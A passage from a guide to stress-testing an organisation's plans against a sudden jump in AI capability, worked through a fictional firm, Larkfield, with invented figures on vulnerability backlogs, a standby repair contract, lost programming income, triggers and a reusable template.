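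Another commenter on Sempere's post objected to the whole exercise because researchers can make almost anything look continuous in hindsight by finding the right graph, which doesn't help people who are taken by surprise. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* similarly distinguishes a sudden jump from fast but continuous progress. Larkfield could fail in either case, because it needs three months to find staff.

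The history is more useful for showing how jumps happen. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how aeroplanes got faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because they couldn't fly far enough. When one crossed without stopping in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liner. Larkfield should therefore look for AI abilities that are improving steadily but lack one thing they need to be useful to its clients or attackers.

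Grace also found that the rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and that in 14 of those at least one sharp change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but it is still a reason to assume that a lead will last rather than expect the old trend to catch up soon.

The third guide is a fixed multiple of the trend. If AI improves at *k* times its usual pace for *m* months, it ends up (*k* − 1) × *m* months ahead, so three times the usual pace for six months gives a lead of 12 months. This is easy to calculate and repeat, but nothing in the data justifies choosing three as the multiple. It also assumes that every ability speeds up equally and that the gain builds over six months, though it may arrive all at once.

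Larkfield chooses a lead of 12 months, close to the central estimate for Mythos Preview and equal to the result from the fixed multiple. It uses the history of technology only to decide that the lead should last.

| Quantity | Larkfield's shock |
|---|---|
| Size | 12 months ahead of trend |
| Speed | 2 months |
| Breadth | Hacking and routine programming |
| Diffusion lag | None for software suppliers with early access, 3 months for Larkfield's clients, 5 months for attackers |
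| Persistence | The lead stays the same |

Larkfield includes programming in the shock because programming brings in 40 per cent of its revenue. This makes the shock harsher than April's, because Mythos Preview was just under four months ahead of the faster trend on METR's software tests.

### Effects and pass marks

The managers next write down what would happen and when:

- **January 2027:** A developer announces the model. Software suppliers use it to search their products, and the number of flaws that Larkfield must fix rises from 30 to 150 a month.
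- **April:** Clients start asking for lower prices. The security team's extra staff arrive, and so do the 36 junior programmers, to whom Larkfield has already promised jobs.
- **June:** Attackers get an open-weight model with similar abilities and can search for flaws that Larkfield hasn't fixed.
- **July:** The surge in new flaws ends, but Larkfield has lost half its income from routine programming.

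A fivefold rise in flaws has a recent precedent. The Bank of England reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks listed 26 flaws in May 2026, when it usually lists fewer than five.

The managers set the pass marks before calculating anything, so that they can't adjust the marks to suit the result. In the first three months, Larkfield must never have more than 60 unfixed flaws, the number that normally arrives in two months. It must also end 2027 with at least £4 million in cash, enough to cover about a month's costs.

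### The backlog of flaws

The backlog each month is the previous backlog plus new flaws minus fixes. The security team can fix 40 a month until April and 100 after that.

| End of month | New flaws per month | Fixes per month | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 40 | 110 |
| 2 | 150 | 40 | 220 |
| 3 | 150 | 40 | 330 |
| 4 | 150 | 100 | 380 |
| 5 | 150 | 100 | 430 |
| 6 | 150 | 100 | 480 |
| 12 | 60 | 100 | 240 |
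| 18 | 60 | 100 | 0 |

The plan fails in the third week of January, when the backlog passes 60. If new flaws fall to 60 a month after the surge, the team reduces the backlog by 40 a month and needs another year to clear it.

Most of the danger comes after the surge. If each flaw left open for a month counts as one flaw-month, the 18 months contain about 4,600 flaw-months, and almost two-thirds fall after the end of June. By then attackers also have the open-weight model. A manager who declared the crisis over in July, when the number of new flaws fell, would end the emergency response just as the backlog peaked.

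The fall to 60 a month may also be too optimistic. The Bank of England tells firms to plan for a higher volume of flaws as a possible lasting condition, not a temporary surge. The time to clear the backlog is

backlog ÷ (fixes per month − new flaws per month).

If new flaws fell only to 80 a month, the team would need two years. At 100 or more, it would never finish.

### The breaking point

Some of the managers doubt that flaws would really rise fivefold, so they also run a reverse stress test. If the backlog starts at zero and must not exceed 60 in three months, the largest number of new flaws the team can handle is

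40 + 60 ÷ 3 = 60 a month.

The plan therefore fails at twice the normal number. A manager who thinks a fivefold rise is absurd may still accept that the number could double.

By the same formula, Larkfield would need to fix 130 flaws a month from the first day to handle 150 new ones a month. Bringing forward the extra staff due in April wouldn't be enough, because the team would then fix 100 a month and still have a backlog of 150 after three months.

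Larkfield can change the order of the work at almost no expense. Suppose a quarter of the new flaws, about 38 a month, are in systems that anyone can reach over the internet. The existing team could fix all of those promptly by doing them first. The backlog would be as long as before, but would contain only flaws that attackers could use after getting in some other way. The team would still have to identify the urgent flaws correctly, and clients may object to waiting for the rest. Larkfield adopts this rule before considering anything that costs money.

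### What is a standby contract worth?

Dewar and colleagues distinguish shaping actions, which make an assumption less likely to fail, from hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. One shaping action for Larkfield would be to retire old software so that fewer flaws appear. Its main hedging action is a standby contract. For £200,000 a year, an outside firm would keep engineers available to fix another 90 flaws a month for up to six months. The contract would keep the backlog just within the limit and, with Larkfield's own extra staff, clear it by mid-May, before attackers get the open-weight model.

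Larkfield estimates that the shock would otherwise cost it £4 million in compensation, repairs and lost clients, even with the urgent flaws fixed first. The contract is worth buying if

yearly chance × £4 million > £200,000,

which means a chance above 5 per cent a year.

The 5 per cent threshold is for a jump that causes the loss. If only half of all such jumps would cost Larkfield £4 million, the chance of a jump has to exceed 10 per cent. The contract may also fail when Larkfield needs it, because the same jump would lead the outside firm's other clients to call at the same time. If the firm could serve only half of them, the threshold would double again, to 20 per cent. Larkfield should therefore ask how many clients share the engineers and pay for reserved places, not just for a place in the queue. An extra charge of £1 million for each emergency would raise the original 5 per cent threshold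 to 6.7 per cent.

Larkfield asks ten outside forecasters how likely a jump in AI's hacking ability is to cost the firm £4 million in the next 12 months if it has no contract. Seven say 2 per cent and three say 15. The median is 2 per cent, well below the threshold, but the mean is (7 × 2 + 3 × 15) ÷ 10, or 5.9 per cent, just above it.

At 5.9 per cent, the contract is worth an average of £236,000 a year, only £36,000 more than it costs. On average, Larkfield wastes £120,000 a year by buying it if the seven are right, and loses £400,000 a year by not buying it if the three are right. The managers should read the forecasters' explanations before deciding. Suppose two of the three say that Larkfield looks after old payment systems for several clients, which the other forecasters hadn't considered. The managers can check this in a morning, and if it is true, they should give the higher forecasts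 more weight.

The 0.1 per cent from the history of technology is the chance of a much larger jump, so it does not show that the contract is a bad purchase. Larkfield can also reasonably pay somewhat more than the average loss it avoids, as people do when they insure their houses, because losing £4 million would take almost half its cash. Larkfield buys the contract for one year and arranges to ask the forecasters again before renewing it.

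### Lost programming work and new staff

In the other branch of the test, clients use the new model for routine programming or move to a cheaper competitor. Larkfield normally earns £1.6 million a month from this work. It loses a quarter of that income from April to June and half from July to December.

| 2027 | £ million (all invented) |
|---|---|
| Cash at the start | 9.0 |
| Normal surplus | +2.4 |
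| Lost programming income | −6.0 |
| Pay and other costs for 36 junior programmers | −1.6 |
| Cash at the end | 3.8 |

Larkfield misses its £4 million pass mark by about £200,000. Without the new programmers, it would end the year with £5.4 million. The hiring plan fails if programming income falls by more than 48 per cent, whereas with no new staff the firm would still pass after a fall of almost 62 per cent. These limits are more useful than the assumed fall of half, because a test of AI's abilities can't show what clients will pay.

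The cash balance at the end of December also doesn't show how fast the money is running out. With all 36 new staff, Larkfield would be losing £780,000 a month by then and would have less than five months of cash left. Even without them, it would have only nine. If Larkfield passes the test, it has time to change what it sells, but its old business is still not viable.

Running the two branches together changes the result. A £4 million security loss in the same year would leave Larkfield about £200,000 short of what it needs to pay its bills. The combination could also have a benefit, because programmers who lose client work in April could learn to fix flaws by July. If they fixed an extra 40 a month, the team could clear the backlog of 480 in six months instead of 12.

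Larkfield decides to offer half the junior jobs now and the other half in six months if no trigger has gone off by then. The programmers it hires will spend their first month with the security team, so they can help with a surge.

### If AI barely improves

A company that tests only for fast progress will tend to prepare too much. Larkfield therefore also tests its plan against three years in which AI hardly improves, flaws stay at 30 a month and clients keep buying routine programming. Each junior programmer would then earn the firm £25,000 a year more than they cost, and the firm would forgo that amount for every junior job it left empty.

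| Plan (all figures invented) | Cash at the end of 2027 after both parts of the shock | Cost over three years if AI barely improves |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | −£0.2 million | None |
| Standby contract, half the jobs delayed by six months | £4.4 million | £0.8 million |
| Standby contract, no new junior programmers | £5.2 million | £3.3 million |

The middle plan passes after the shock and costs relatively little if the shock never comes. Cancelling all the jobs would leave Larkfield with £800,000 more after the shock, but would cost an extra £2.5 million in the slow scenario. Larkfield would prefer that only if it thought the shock was very likely.

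The middle plan relies heavily on the standby contract. If the outside engineers didn't come and Larkfield suffered the full £4 million loss, it would end the year with £400,000. The plan also has no spare capacity, because the contract raises the breaking point from 60 new flaws a month to exactly 150. At 180 a month, the backlog would reach 150 after three months. The managers accept the narrow margin for 2027 because a larger contract would cost more than their forecast justifies, but they record it so that nobody later assumes the plan passed comfortably.

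The slow scenario also exposes a problem unrelated to preparing for a jump. The 2029 budget includes £1.5 million of savings from AI tools that may never arrive. Larkfield removes the savings from the budget until there is evidence that the tools can deliver them.

### Larkfield's triggers

Dewar and colleagues call their version of triggers "signposts" and warn that these must be unambiguous and not the result of a deliberate attempt to mislead. Larkfield therefore doesn't use developers' own announcements as triggers. It gives each trigger an owner and a deadline.

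| Trigger | Action | Owner | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 or more new flaws in a week | Call in the outside engineers | Head of security | 24 hours |
| An external evaluation puts a model at least 6 months ahead in hacking, and the gain isn't due to a change in the test | Rehearse the call-out and rerun the security branch | Head of security | 2 weeks |
| A new model completes 30 of Larkfield's own 40 programming tasks | Hold the second group of jobs and review prices | Finance director | 1 month |
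| Two large clients ask for price cuts of more than 20 per cent | Start retraining programmers | Chief executive | 1 month |
| No jump and no surge in flaws for 12 months | Ask whether the standby contract is still worth its price | Finance director | Before renewal |

The threshold of 16 is a compromise between avoiding false alarms and detecting a rise quickly. Larkfield normally gets about seven new flaws a week. If they arrive independently, chance alone will produce a week with 16 or more about once in eight years. With a threshold of 13, Larkfield would get more than one false alarm a year. With the threshold at 16, a fivefold rise would set off the alarm in the first week, but a twofold rise would take about three weeks on average. In practice, flaws often arrive in batches, when a supplier publishes many fixes at once, so Larkfield should check the threshold against its own records.

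The last trigger lets Larkfield reduce its preparations. Without it, the firm might keep paying for the contract because nobody wants to be the person who cancelled it just before a crisis.

### A one-page template

An organisation can use the following template to test its own plan. If its answers don't fit on one page, it is probably testing too many things at once.

| Step | What to write down | Mistake to avoid |
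|---|---|---|
| Plan | Its aim, period and budget | Testing a summary that leaves out the staffing plan |
| Assumptions | Up to six about AI, marked load-bearing, vulnerable or both | Letting only the plan's authors write the list |
| Shock | Size in months, speed, breadth, diffusion lag and persistence | Using a headline score without checking how the test changed |
| Effects | What happens each month to work, staff, suppliers and cash | Treating each effect as if it happened alone |
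| Pass mark | A number and a date for each essential service | Choosing it after seeing the result |
| Result | Pass or fail, and when the plan first fails | Stopping when the surge ends |
| Breaking point | The smallest change that causes failure | Arguing about the largest imaginable one |
| Remedy | Its cost, the loss it prevents and the break-even chance | Assuming it will work when everyone needs it |
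| Forecast | The pooled chance, the highest forecasts and the reasons for them | Comparing only the median with the break-even chance |
| Slow progress | What the preparations cost if AI barely improves | Leaving this step out after a frightening result |
| Triggers | Observable result, action, owner and deadline | Having no trigger for reducing preparations |
| Next test | Date and person responsible | Waiting for the next annual plan |

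### When to repeat it

Larkfield's security team counts new flaws every week, which takes a few minutes. Within two weeks of a surprising external evaluation, the managers check whether the reported gain is real, put its size into the test and redo the arithmetic. They don't need to rewrite the whole scenario.

Every three months, Larkfield updates the trend, the cash figures and the number of flaws its team can fix, and runs the newest models on its own 40 tasks. If it repeated the test only once a year, each test would start from a badly outdated trend.

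Twice a year, Larkfield calls the outside engineers without warning and measures how long they take to start work. If they arrived two weeks late during the shock, the backlog would reach about 100 instead of 60, and the plan would fail. Larkfield runs the full test every autumn, before it makes job offers and renews the contract. Someone who didn't write the plan chooses the shock.
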